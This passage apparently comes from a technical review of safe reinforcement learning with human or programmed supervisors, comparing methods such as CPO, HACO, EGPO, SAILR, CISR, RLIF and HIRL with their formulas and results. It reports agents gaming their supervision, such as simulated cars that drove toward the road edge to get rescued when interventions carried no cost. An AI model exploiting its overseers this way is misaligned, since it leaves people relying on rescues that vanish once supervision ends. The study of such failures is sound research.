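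This works only if the learner can estimate future cost well. At the setting of 0.5 that Achiam and colleagues used for CPO's cost estimates, a takeover ten steps after a mistake has a direct weight of less than a thousandth. Nearly all the information has to come from the value network, which must already have learned that leaving the path leads to a takeover.

Delay does more damage when the policy learns by copying the supervisor. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) describe a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the person takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. They tested the effect on a simulated humanoid supervised by a program, using HG-DAgger, which trains a policy to imitate the supervisor's actions during takeovers. With equally large sets of corrections,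 average reward was 4,165 for short delays, 3,714 for average ones and 3,343 for long ones.

Their remedy is to learn the cost function. They assume that the supervisor adds up the errors in a recent window of steps and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$. After each takeover, the supervisor rates how late it was on a four-point scale, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that had happened or could no longer be prevented). The ratings stand in for $\alpha$ and allow comparisons between stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a level-3 takeover must contain more error than an uninterrupted stretch supervised at level 2. A stretch that led to a level-1 takeover can't be ranked against an uninterrupted stretch at level 3, because the supervisor may have tolerated larger errors in the latter.

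If $C_i$ is the total learned cost of stretch $i$, the model gives the probability that $i$ is worse than $j$ as

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i} + e^{C_j}},$$

and training adjusts the costs to make the known comparisons likely. Comparisons alone were not enough. Zhu and colleagues also took the human's actions, added random noise and trained the model to assign a cost equal to the size of the noise.

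In Zhu and colleagues' simulated highway task with human supervision, the car travelled 928 units on average, and 34% of runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road. With HG-DAgger, it travelled 510 units and 85% of runs ended that way. The failure rate rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers used the tolerance they had asked for instead of the person's own rating. A cost learned like this could replace the 0-or-1 cost in a CMDP, but Zhu and colleagues use it to guide imitation and do not limit its total.

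### Supervisors whose standards change

A limit on interventions allows more dangerous behaviour if the supervisor becomes more tolerant. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor starts to trust it and stops it on 20% of short-route runs instead of 40%, although the route is as dangerous as before. The best policy within a limit of 0.1 stops per run now takes the short route 44% of the time instead of 21%. By the supervisor's original standards, this policy would cause 0.19 stops per run, nearly twice the limit, but the recorded rate would stay within it.

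Zhu and colleagues expect this kind of drift and build it into their experiments by asking for a higher tolerance as the policy improves. They do not test whether people become more tolerant on their own, but they do notice supervisors failing to react in time or waiting to see whether the car would recover.

An advantage of CPO is that it collects new data for every update, so its cost estimates always follow the supervisor's current standards. HACO and EGPO reuse stored experience, which mixes judgements made under different standards. A model trained to stand in for the supervisor would at least apply the same standards throughout.

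### Why takeovers do not fit CPO's estimates

CPO predicts the cost of a new policy from episodes that the current policy produced, but in a supervised episode the supervisor chooses some of the actions. Whether this invalidates CPO's estimates depends on what the operator wants to optimise.

One option is to treat the supervisor as part of the environment and the proposal as the policy's action. If $q(s,a)$ is the probability of an intervention and $\pi_h$ the supervisor's policy, the transition probabilities become

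$$\tilde P(s'|s,a) = (1-q(s,a))\,P(s'|s,a) + q(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}_{a_h\sim\pi_h}\left[P(s'|s,a_h)\right].$$

In this environment, the current policy produced all the data, so CPO's estimates and bounds apply unchanged if the supervisor reacts consistently. The state must include whether the supervisor has already taken control, because the policy's proposals have no effect during a takeover.

But this finds the best policy for supervised operation. Suppose one in ten rushes at the crossing ends in a collision unless someone intervenes. With the supervisor present, a robot that proposes to rush half the time carries out only 15 rushes in 100 crossings, so it collides on 1.5% of crossings, compared with 5% on its own. Its training data therefore make rushing look much less dangerous than it will be without the supervisor.

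The alternative is to optimise the policy that will later run alone. The recorded states then come from the wrong distribution, because the supervisor has steered the robot away from many states it would reach unaided. The recorded actions also come from the wrong distribution, but the learner can partly correct for that by reweighting them. The policy rushes on 50% of crossings and the data contain rushes on 15%, so each executed rush should count about 3.3 times. If the supervisor blocked every rush, the data would contain no rushes to reweight and no information about what happens when the robot rushes.

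An intervention cost reduces the difference between the two problems. Until the first takeover, a run is the same with or without a supervisor, so a policy that seldom triggers takeovers behaves almost the same either way. The difference is largest early in training, when the policy still triggers many takeovers.

HACO and EGPO both aim to train a policy that can run alone. They build on SAC, which can learn from data that another policy produced, and add a technique for learning from fixed datasets. This approach needs much less supervision. HACO's entire training took 30,000 steps, fewer than CPO used for a single update in its original experiments.

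### HACO

HACO gets no reward from the environment and learns from the human's actions, the timing of the takeovers and the car's unsupervised driving. (In shared-autonomy work by Tan and colleagues in 2022, the roles are reversed and the machine intervenes on the person.)

The data come from a mixture of the two drivers:

$$\pi_b(a|s) = \big(1-I(s,a)\big)\,\pi_n(a|s) + G(s)\,\pi_h(a|s).$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the policy being trained, $I(s,a)$ is 1 if the human rejects action $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $G(s)$ is the probability that the policy proposes an action the human rejects. The mixture keeps the accepted proposals and assigns the remaining probability to the human's actions.

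To replace the missing reward, HACO learns a proxy value $Q(s,a)$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(y - Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2 + I(s,a_n)\big(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\big)\right],$$

where $\hat a$ is the executed action. The last term applies only during takeovers, when it lowers the value of the policy's proposal and raises that of the human's action. It applies at every step of a takeover, so the policy still learns from proposals after the first one, even though they carry no intervention cost. The squared term passes these preferences back to earlier states through the target

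$$y = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_n}\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi_n(a'|s')\right],$$

which has the same form as the usual update for a value function, but with no reward in it. The logarithm adds a bonus for varied actions, which encourages exploration.

Li and colleagues warn that maximising this proxy value alone would fail, because it describes the mixture of the two drivers and not the policy on its own. The car could raise it by driving towards the edge of the road, where the human would take over and drive well. HACO therefore also learns an intervention value, the expected total of future intervention costs:

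$$Q^{int}(s_t,a_t) = C(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_n}\left[Q^{int}(s_{t+1},a')\right].$$

$C$ is the cosine cost at the first step of a takeover and zero at all other steps. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a_n) - \alpha\log\pi_n(a_n|s) - Q^{int}(s,a_n)\right].$$

HACO's objective gives the intervention value a fixed weight of 1. Li and colleagues describe HACO as using constrained optimisation, but the objective has no limit and no adjustable multiplier, so the intervention term is a fixed penalty. The operator cannot choose how many interventions to accept. The weight of 1 is also hard to interpret because the proxy value is not measured in units of reward.

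The HACO experiments used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 50 road layouts for training and 50 others for testing. The car had to reach a destination through traffic and scattered obstacles, and each collision counted as a safety violation. The human supervised the car only during training. Two of the baselines, HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), imitate the supervisor, and IWR gives extra weight to the human's corrections. The other baselines in the table trained without a supervisor and used collisions as a programmed cost.

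| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Test success | Violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| SAC, fixed penalty | 1 million | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |
| SAC, learned multiplier | 1 million | 1,840 | 73% | 0.72 |
| CPO | 1 million | 4,360 | 21% | 1.71 |

HACO produced a final policy about as good as that of SAC with a fixed penalty, but it took far fewer steps and caused about 1% as many violations in training. The human drove for about 8,300 of the 30,000 steps, and the human's share fell as training went on. The session took about 50 minutes. At that pace, a person would need about 28 hours to supervise the million steps that CPO used.

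HACO did less well in CARLA, another driving simulator. It reached a success rate of only 35%, the same as PPO, but it took 8,000 steps to get there while PPO took 500,000.

Li and colleagues also changed parts of the method and the supervision, running some of these variants only once.

| Version | Test return | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| HACO | 349 | 83% |
| Fewer but longer takeovers | 220 | 40% |
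| No intervention cost | 85 | 0% |
| Constant cost of 1 | 23 | 0% |

Without the intervention cost, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to rely on the human to take over. In testing, no human took over, and the car left the road.

The supervisor's habits also shaped the final policy. When the supervisor took over less often but drove for longer each time, the success rate halved. People tend to slow the car down when they take over, and the policy learned to drive slowly and to yield often at intersections.

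### EGPO

EGPO comes closer to CPO's problem because it sets a limit of 20 supervised steps per episode. Peng and colleagues adjust the penalty for a supervised step with the PID method. They state the limit for the discounted total, but their formula for the penalty uses the undiscounted count, which makes the limit much stricter. At a discount factor of 0.99, a car could drive alone for about 160 steps, need supervision at every later step and still meet a discounted limit of 20.

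Their experiments also used MetaDrive, and they repeated each one five times. The full method succeeded in 85% of test episodes. Success fell to 67% with an ordinary learned multiplier instead of PID control. It fell to zero without an intervention cost, and the car again drove straight towards the edge of the road. This makes the similar result from HACO more convincing, because HACO tested the removal of the intervention cost in only one run.

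Peng and colleagues describe the supervisor's data as highly off-policy, meaning very different from what the learner would produce itself. Yet removing the technique they added for such data lowered success only from 85% to 80%, which is within the margin of error. Removing the reward lowered success to 79%. The supervisor's actions and interventions were apparently almost enough to teach the task, and HACO later dropped the reward.

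The results depended on how strict and how competent the supervisor was. Performance fell as the supervisor's minimum probability for accepting a proposal rose above 0.05. If the supervisor rejects everything, no policy can meet the limit, and the multiplier grows until it damages training. Learners also performed worse with supervisors that could complete only 60% or 30% of test episodes themselves.

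In a small trial with a human supervisor on a single map, EGPO reached 90% success after 15,000 steps. SAC with a learned multiplier took 185,000 steps to reach 94%.

The EGPO experiments also include CPO but add nothing to HACO's comparison, because the CPO results almost certainly come from the same runs. The test return, violations and success rate are identical in the two papers, including the margins of error. However, Peng and colleagues report about 200,000 steps per run, while Li and colleagues report 1 million.

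### Modelling when people intervene

HACO and EGPO take each intervention as a verdict on the proposed action. But a person beside a moving robot usually cannot see what it is about to do and has to guess. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE* (2025), model that guess. They assume that people intervene when their own action seems clearly better than what they expect from the robot:

$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s,a_h) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\left[Q(s,a')\right] - c\Big).$$

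$Q$ is the value of an action for the task, $\hat\pi$ is the person's mental model of the robot, $c$ is the effort of intervening and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $c = 1$, the person intervenes 16% of the time when the two actions seem equally good and 98% of the time when the robot's action seems worse by 3.

The decision not to intervene is therefore informative too. If a person could easily have taken over and didn't, the robot's expected action was probably acceptable. Not intervening is weaker evidence of this when taking over requires a lot of effort.

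MILE trains two networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's mental model. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's $Q$ value, so it can replace differences in $Q$ with differences in the logarithm of the person's action probabilities. The policy network learns both to match the person's actions during takeovers and to account for when takeovers happen. MILE uses neither a reward nor an intervention cost.

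In most of the simulated tasks, MILE did better than methods that imitate or penalise interventions, but the simulated people followed MILE's model, which gave it an advantage. The tests with real people are more informative. A robot arm learned to put a block through a tightly fitting hole with 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each. In a study with ten participants, MILE predicted interventions better than a neural network classifier did. But MILE uses only the current state, so it cannot represent a person who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

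This model complicates the use of interventions as costs. If people react to what they expect, they may take over from a robot with a poor record but let one they trust carry out the same proposal. The cost of an action then depends on the robot's past behaviour, which a CMDP does not allow unless the state includes that behaviour.

### Allowing for inconsistent corrections

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, take the quality of the corrections into account. Their method, SiLRI, limits how far the policy may move from the human's typical action, and loosens the limit where people act inconsistently:

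$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mu_\pi(s)-\mu_\beta(s)\|\le\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)\ \text{ for every } s.$$

Here $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the policy's action, and $\mu_\beta(s)$ and $\sigma_\beta(s)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human's actions in state $s$, estimated by a network trained on demonstrations and corrections. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how tight the limit is. People pick up an object in much the same way each time, so the policy has to stay close to their actions during the pickup. Their actions vary more when they try to hang the object on a small hook, so the policy can rely more on reward in that step.

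CPO has one multiplier for the whole task, but SiLRI needs one for every state. A network supplies them, and the policy minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|^2\Big],$$

where $\beta(s)$ is the human's mean action. $\lambda(s)$ rises when the policy is too far from the human and falls towards zero when it is close enough. In one task, its average quickly rose above 1 and later settled near 0.3, so the policy relied mostly on imitation at first and mostly on reward later.

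Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with real robot arms. SiLRI reached 100% success after an hour on the hardest task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook. HG-DAgger fell to 40% as more imperfect corrections accumulated, and two other reinforcement learning methods never completed the task on their own. On another task, replacing $\lambda(s)$ with a constant of 0.5 made early learning equally fast, but performance fell later.

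Inconsistency is an imperfect sign of poor corrections. A supervisor who is always too cautious acts consistently, so SiLRI would keep the policy close to those overcautious actions. HACO's supervisors, who kept slowing the car down, may have been cautious in this way.

SiLRI does not assign a cost to interventions or limit their number, and its guidelines for supervisors show how training needs can conflict with a consistent cost. Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every small mistake made the policy too reliant on help. They asked supervisors to let the robot explore after a serious error and to step in early only if it had made the same error twice in the same place. If interventions had a cost, the robot would incur it only the third time it made the same mistake.

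## What a policy learns when interventions are penalised

A policy that seldom needs interventions can still be unsafe on its own, because each remaining intervention may prevent an accident. But the intervention rate does limit how unsafe it can be. Since supervised and unsupervised runs don't differ until the first intervention, if the policy has an accident when it runs alone, the supervisor would either have intervened earlier in that run or have missed the danger. So

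$$P(\text{accident alone}) \le P(\text{at least one intervention}) + P(\text{accident before any intervention}).$$

Suppose the delivery robot keeps to its limit of 0.1 interventions per run, and the supervisor misses an accident on 0.5% of runs. Without supervision, the robot would have an accident on at most 10.5% of runs. The actual rate is lower if some interventions were unnecessary. An operator who needs a guarantee that accidents occur on at most 1% of runs would have to set the limit at 0.005 interventions per run.

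Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, prove a general version of this result. If the limit on interventions plus the limit on accidents under supervision is no higher than the accident limit for unsupervised use, every policy that meets the first two limits also meets the third. This holds however the operator trains the policy, so it would apply to CPO too, provided the limits apply to undiscounted totals and the policy actually meets them.

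*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses the same comparison of supervised and unsupervised runs, but its method, SAILR, has no cost limit. SAILR trains the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a fixed penalty.

### Comparing each action with the backup policy

The supervisor in SAILR is a program with a backup policy, such as braking to a stop. Let $\hat Q_C(s,a)$ be its estimate of the probability that the robot enters an unsafe state if it takes action $a$ and the backup policy then takes over. (Later accidents count for less, because the estimate is discounted.) Let $\hat Q_C(s,\pi_{\text{back}})$ be the same estimate when the backup policy also chooses the first action. The supervisor intervenes when

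$$\hat Q_C(s,a) - \hat Q_C(s,\pi_{\text{back}}) > \eta,$$

where the threshold $\eta$ is the extra danger it tolerates.

If braking leaves a 1% chance of a crash and $\eta$ is 0.05, the supervisor allows an action with a 3% chance and blocks one with a 10% chance. In a state where even braking leads to a crash 90% of the time, it allows an action with a 92% chance. If the supervisor instead blocked every action above a fixed level of danger, it would take over permanently in that state, even though the backup policy rarely prevents a crash there. Comparing each action's risk with that of braking leaves the policy free to look for a way to avoid the crash.

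If the estimates are exact and the threshold is zero, the supervised robot is at least as safe as the backup policy. This follows from the identity CPO uses to predict costs, because if no step adds expected danger relative to the backup policy, the whole run doesn't either. The backup policy therefore has to be safe only from the starting states, not from every state the robot might reach.

### Ending the episode at the first intervention

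SAILR trains the policy on a substitute problem that is identical to the real one until an intervention. The blocked proposal then earns −1 and the episode ends. Since rewards in the real problem lie between 0 and 1, the policy loses both the penalty and everything it could have earned afterwards. (With negative rewards, an early end could be attractive.)

If the supervisor blocks the robot's 51st proposal and brakes, SAILR keeps the first 50 steps, adds the blocked proposal with its reward of −1, and leaves the braking out of the policy's training data. The resulting data are exactly what the policy would have produced by acting alone in the substitute problem, so methods such as PPO can use them without correcting for the mismatch that the supervisor's takeovers otherwise create. The policy also gains nothing from the backup policy's actions, so it has no reason to rely on being rescued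 the way HACO's car did without an intervention cost.

The discarded steps are still useful to the supervisor, which can use them to improve its estimates of danger.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns the trained policy $\hat\pi$ when it runs in the real problem without supervision. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, it bounds the loss in return and the probability of an accident:

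$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_I(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,$$

$$J_C(\hat\pi) \le \hat Q_C(s_0,\pi_{\text{back}}) + \frac{\min(\sigma+\eta,\;2\gamma)}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

$P_I(\pi^*)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ would trigger an intervention, with later interventions discounted. The training error $\varepsilon$ is the difference in return between $\hat\pi$ and the best policy for the substitute problem.

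If the best policy would trigger an intervention with probability 0.001 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the first term is 0.2, out of a possible return of 100. The proof gives about half of that, because an intervention reduces the return by at most 100 in lost rewards plus the penalty of 1. The term grows in proportion to the probability, so it is 20 at a probability of 0.1. From 0.5 upwards the bound is useless, because the term is at least as large as the whole possible return.

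This results from a supervisor intervening too often. The policy gets no experience of what follows a blocked action, however valuable it is. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy that never triggers an intervention, the first term is zero, and $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Any loss beyond $\varepsilon$ comes from behaviour the supervisor ruled out. A better backup policy reduces this loss. Wagener and colleagues prove that, among the safest rules with a threshold of zero, the one built on the safest possible backup policy leaves the learner the most room to explore.

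The safety bound starts from the backup policy's estimated danger at the beginning of an episode. Each later step can add at most $\eta$, the amount the supervisor tolerates, plus $\sigma$, the largest amount by which its estimates understate the danger from one step to the next. The same bound, without the $\varepsilon$ term, applies to the supervised robot throughout training.

In practice the safety bound is weak. At a discount factor of 0.99, a threshold of 0.2, which Wagener and colleagues used in one of their experiments, adds 20 to a bound on a probability. A training error $\varepsilon$ of 1, only 1% of the maximum return, is also enough to make the bound useless. The error term is $\varepsilon$ divided by the size of the penalty, so a smaller penalty weakens the bound further. The theorem uses a penalty of 1, and the experiments used 2 on one task and 0.1 on the other.

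The theorem also applies to a policy that has stopped learning. If training continued without the supervisor, the policy would receive no more penalties, and Saunders and colleagues found in Atari games that programs can forget earlier penalties.

### Why every blocked action needs an alternative

The theorem requires that whenever the supervisor would block an action, the policy has another action in the same state that the supervisor would allow. Suppose instead that a robot can follow a path that earns 1 at each of 20 steps and then leads to an unavoidable intervention, and that its only other path earns nothing. With a penalty of 1 and no discounting, the best policy takes the first path, for a total return of 19. Without the supervisor, the same policy leads the robot into the danger that the intervention would have prevented.

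If an allowed action is always available, the best policy for the substitute problem never triggers an intervention, however small the penalty is. Replacing a blocked action with an allowed one avoids the penalty, and the policy can't earn less than zero afterwards.

When a policy has no alternatives, the penalty has to outweigh all the reward the policy can collect before the intervention. Discounting raises the penalty required because it shrinks penalties that come late. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 20-step path needs a penalty above 22, and a 200-step path would need one above 646. Wagener and colleagues warn that very large penalties make the policy's gradient estimates too noisy.

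Limiting interventions, as CPO does, doesn't require guessing this number. With a limit of 0.1 interventions per run, the robot could take the 20-step path on at most 10% of runs, and the Lagrange multiplier would be 20. Once it was alone, the robot would still meet the danger on those runs, because the limit only prevents the expected number of interventions from exceeding 0.1 per run.

The comparison rule in SAILR guarantees that the learner always has an action that won't trigger an intervention, provided the backup policy uses only actions available to the learner. The least dangerous of the learner's actions can't be more dangerous than the backup policy's choice, so the supervisor always allows it. This guarantee doesn't extend to a supervisor with an emergency stop, or to a person who always takes over at a particular junction.

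### SAILR in simulation

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, a point robot and a two-legged runner called a half-cheetah. The point robot's task was a version of CPO's Circle task, with a circle of radius 5 and a safe strip that extended 2.5 units to either side of the centre. The half-cheetah earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body between 0.4 and 1 units above the ground.

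The three baselines were CPO, a primal-dual method with PPO, and a version of that method that also used a learned estimate of danger to filter out unsafe actions. Each experiment had 10 training runs for the point robot and 8 for the half-cheetah.

On the point robot's task, all three versions of SAILR earned more return than the baselines, were safer after training, and had far fewer unsafe episodes during it. One version estimated danger with neural networks, and the other two used a model of the robot's physics, one with the correct mass and one with half of it. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer unsafe training episodes than the baselines, and its final return was similar to CPO's.

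These results are weaker evidence about CPO than they seem. CPO incurred a cost for entering the unsafe region, not for triggering interventions, and it trained without a backup policy or model to protect it. It also used batches of 4,000 steps, less than a tenth the size of the smallest batches in its original experiments, so its cost estimates were noisier. Training CPO under the same supervisor, with a limit on interventions, would separate the effect of the supervisor from that of the learning method.

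The half-cheetah also shows how a supervisor can prevent accidents in training and still produce an unsafe policy. One version of SAILR intervened only if a model predicted that the next step would take the body outside a slightly narrower height range. It had no unsafe episodes in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe afterwards. Wagener and colleagues think some states left the policy no action that would avoid an intervention. When the body is one step from falling too low, it may be too late to recover. Two other versions planned 16 steps ahead, and their policies stayed safe without supervision.

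The results of varying the penalty support this explanation. With the 16-step supervisor, any penalty above zero was enough for the policy to learn to be safe, as the theory predicts when alternatives exist. With the one-step supervisor, only fairly large penalties worked. With both supervisors, a larger penalty made the policy safer but reduced its return.

SAILR also depended on early warning of danger. In the main experiments, its danger estimates used a cost that rose smoothly as the robot approached the unsafe region. When the cost was 1 inside that region and 0 everywhere else, only the version with the correct physics model kept the point robot safe in training and earned a high return. When the model had the wrong mass, violations accumulated and the return fell.

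### Limiting rescues with CISR

Turchetta and colleagues also want a policy that is safe once the supervisor has gone, but they limit the number of interventions instead of ending the episode. In their method, CISR, a program called the teacher has several ways of rescuing a learner and decides when to switch from one to the next. The learner solves a CMDP with one limit on accidents and another on rescues, using a primal-dual method with PPO rather than CPO.

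In Frozen Lake, the learner crosses a slippery grid without falling into the water. The teacher rescues it near the water and either moves it back one step or returns it to the start. In Lunar Lander, the learner must land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground that it can't sense. The teacher keeps it inside a narrow or wide funnel above the pad and prevents landings that are too fast or tilted. The table gives averages per learner, with success measured after the teacher has gone.

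| Task | Supervision in training | Failures in training | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Best sequence found | 0 | 96.0% |
| | One step back | 0 | 85.0% |
| | Return to start | 0 | 0.0% |
| | None | 3,076 | 76.8% |
| Lunar Lander | Best sequence found | 1.7 | 89.2% |
| | Narrow funnel | 0.9 | 72.7% |
| | Wide funnel | 3.5 | 79.2% |
| | None | 1,251 | 88.5% |

Returning the learner to the start is the extreme case of intervening too much. It made training perfectly safe, but the learner never explored far enough to reach the goal. Moving the learner back one step let it find the goal, but also let it recover from mistakes that would be final without the teacher. The best sequence moved the learner back one step at first and returned it to the start later in training.

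Learners trained with the narrow funnel had the fewest failures in training, but they later crashed on 23% of their unsupervised landings, compared with 7% for learners trained without supervision. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only policies that meet their limits and only episodes as long as those in training. Turchetta and colleagues allowed 500 steps per episode in training but 2,000 in the tests.

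Finding a good sequence takes extra training too. In Frozen Lake, the teacher trained 30 learners before Turchetta and colleagues evaluated its sequence on 10 new ones. The sequence it found for Lunar Lander also worked for learners with noisy sensors or a smaller neural network, so an operator may not have to repeat the search for every robot.

### Learning from interventions alone

Unlike SAILR and CISR, *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) doesn't use a task reward. The step before an intervention gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and an algorithm based on SAC learns to avoid interventions. The supervisor may also take over for a few steps, but RLIF doesn't assume those actions are good.

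In the simulated tests, a program supervised the learner and intervened 95% of the time when its own action was better than the learner's by more than a set amount. It compared the actions using a separate value function, so it could recognise mistakes even when it drove or walked poorly itself. The table compares RLIF with the imitation method HG-DAgger under the weakest supervisors, with scores scaled so that a reference expert gets 100.

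| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF far outperformed its supervisors, but it did much worse when they intervened at random, so most of the useful information was in when they intervened. With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

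A theorem in the same paper explains why a weak supervisor can be enough. If the supervisor's judgements reflect the task well, the learned policy's loss is no larger, apart from an error term, than that of the supervisor's own policy or the policy behind its judgements, whichever is better. Luo and colleagues found that RLIF's performance fell as the value function behind those judgements got worse. They measured task success, not safety, and left the dangers of exploration under supervision to future work.

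A real supervisor may judge only part of the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a lunar lander with a supervisor that stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. The policy trained with RLIF learned to stay off the ground. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it learned only from stops. It would never take the short route, and it would stay at the depot if it could.

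Pronovost and colleagues show that RLIF's objective does not prevent this. Many policies may avoid every intervention, and the most random of them scores highest because of SAC's bonus for varied actions. If that bonus is too large, interventions can become more frequent than under the robot's initial policy.

Their own method, RIFT, keeps the policy close to a starting policy $\pi_0$, which may come from imitating demonstrations. It maximises

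$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)[s_t]\Big)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention and $\omega$ sets how strongly the policy stays close to $\pi_0$. They prove that the best policy for this objective needs no more interventions than $\pi_0$. In the lander task, RIFT learned to land. Across supervisors that ruled out more or less bad behaviour, it consistently improved on the starting policy, while RLIF did well only when interventions ruled out most of it. RIFT needs a starting policy with some knowledge of the task. If a task reward is available, as in CPO and SAILR, the reward can do the same job.

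### When the supervisor is a person

SAILR's rule and RLIF's simulated supervisor both judge each action separately. *Q-OIL* gives evidence that human supervisors respond to the robot's recent progress instead. In its study, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not the person intervened, but people tended to take over after the robot had made little progress for a while or had lost ground.

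The experimenters then simulated a supervisor who intervenes when the value of the robot's situation has risen too little over the last $k$ steps. With this supervisor, six learning methods ranked in the same order as in tests with real people. A simulated supervisor that judged single actions matched those tests less closely. The first supervisor had an advantage because the experimenters had tuned it on human data. Still, RLIF's penalty on the last action before an intervention may often fall on an action that was no worse than the ones before it.

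*Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several earlier steps. It subtracts $\lambda\rho^i$ from the reward at the step $i$ places before the last of these, with $\rho$ at most 1. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the penalty covers three steps, it subtracts 1, 0.5 and 0.25, starting from the last step. Res-HIL penalises only the first few interventions in each episode so that the penalties don't overwhelm the task reward. Later interventions add nothing to the total penalty, so it no longer reflects how much help the policy needs.

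Q-OIL adds a bonus to the steps that the person controls instead of penalising interventions. The bonus encourages the policy to explore in the same direction as the person. With an ordinary value function, it would spread back to earlier states and reward the policy for provoking interventions. A second value function, trained without the bonus, prevents that. Success rates were 10–50% higher than with competing methods, which suggests that when people intervene because a robot is stuck, their actions are worth following even if they are imperfect.

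Inconsistent supervisors also make the results of an action harder to predict. *GAINS* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of returns and chooses actions based on their worse outcomes. In simulation and on two real robots, it learned faster and with less unsafe exploration than earlier intervention methods. These results are evidence about safety during training, but not about what the policy does after supervision ends.

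Another approach is to train the supervisor as well. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), as in the earlier method DESTA, a second learned agent decides when to intervene. It also chooses the correction and decides when to return control, with a person as a backstop. Because this agent learns alongside the policy, its standards can drift during training, as a person's can.

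## Replacing the human supervisor with a trained classifier

People cannot watch a whole training run that lasts millions of steps. In Space Invaders, one of three Atari games that Saunders and colleagues used in their experiments, a person took about 4 hours to label 40,000 frames. The program needed 5 million frames to reach its final level of play, and they estimate that watching all of them would have taken 125 hours. (The program chose an action only once every four frames, and the figures agree if each label covers four frames.) At the same pace, a single CPO update in the original experiments would take between 5 and 10 hours of watching.

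Human Intervention RL (HIRL) uses a person to supervise the agent for the first few hours of training, and a classifier trained on that person's decisions for the rest.

### How the classifier takes over

Two of the researchers blocked and penalised catastrophic actions for the first 4.5 hours. The classifier is a neural network that takes the screen image and the proposed action and scores how likely the human supervisor would be to block that action. Once trained, it blocked actions for 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

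Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a classifier. In Pong the person blocked about one action in 166, so a classifier that never blocked anything would be right 99.4% of the time. Saunders and colleagues cared mainly about misses, so they set a low threshold and blocked every action whose score exceeded it. A very low threshold also blocks many safe actions, so they suggest raising it gradually until the program can learn the game.

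The classifier also needs a safe action to put in place of the blocked one. In Pong it always moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the program's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner the program had to choose again. The action with the lowest score was always allowed, so the program always had at least one action available.

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. In Space Invaders the program must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. The supervisor therefore needed no skill at the games. A mistake that leads to disaster hundreds of frames later would be much harder for a person to recognise and for a classifier to learn.

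Without supervision, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The program encountered situations that the first Road Runner classifier misjudged, and correcting mistakes in the training labels cut the death rate twentyfold. The Pong classifier also worked for programs it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing the catastrophe.

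A low threshold causes a problem if the classifier's interventions also count as the cost in a CMDP. If the classifier wrongly blocks one safe action in a thousand, it adds about one intervention to a 1,000-step run. That is ten times a limit of 0.1 per run, so the policy would have to give up reward to avoid the false alarms. An operator could use two thresholds, a low one for blocking an action and a higher one for counting it towards the cost.

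### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues also trained programs that received a penalty for a catastrophic action but could still carry it out. A person blocked these programs at first, and afterwards only the penalty remained. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than the best total score the program could reach in an episode, so causing a catastrophe never paid. (In Space Invaders the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not be that large.)

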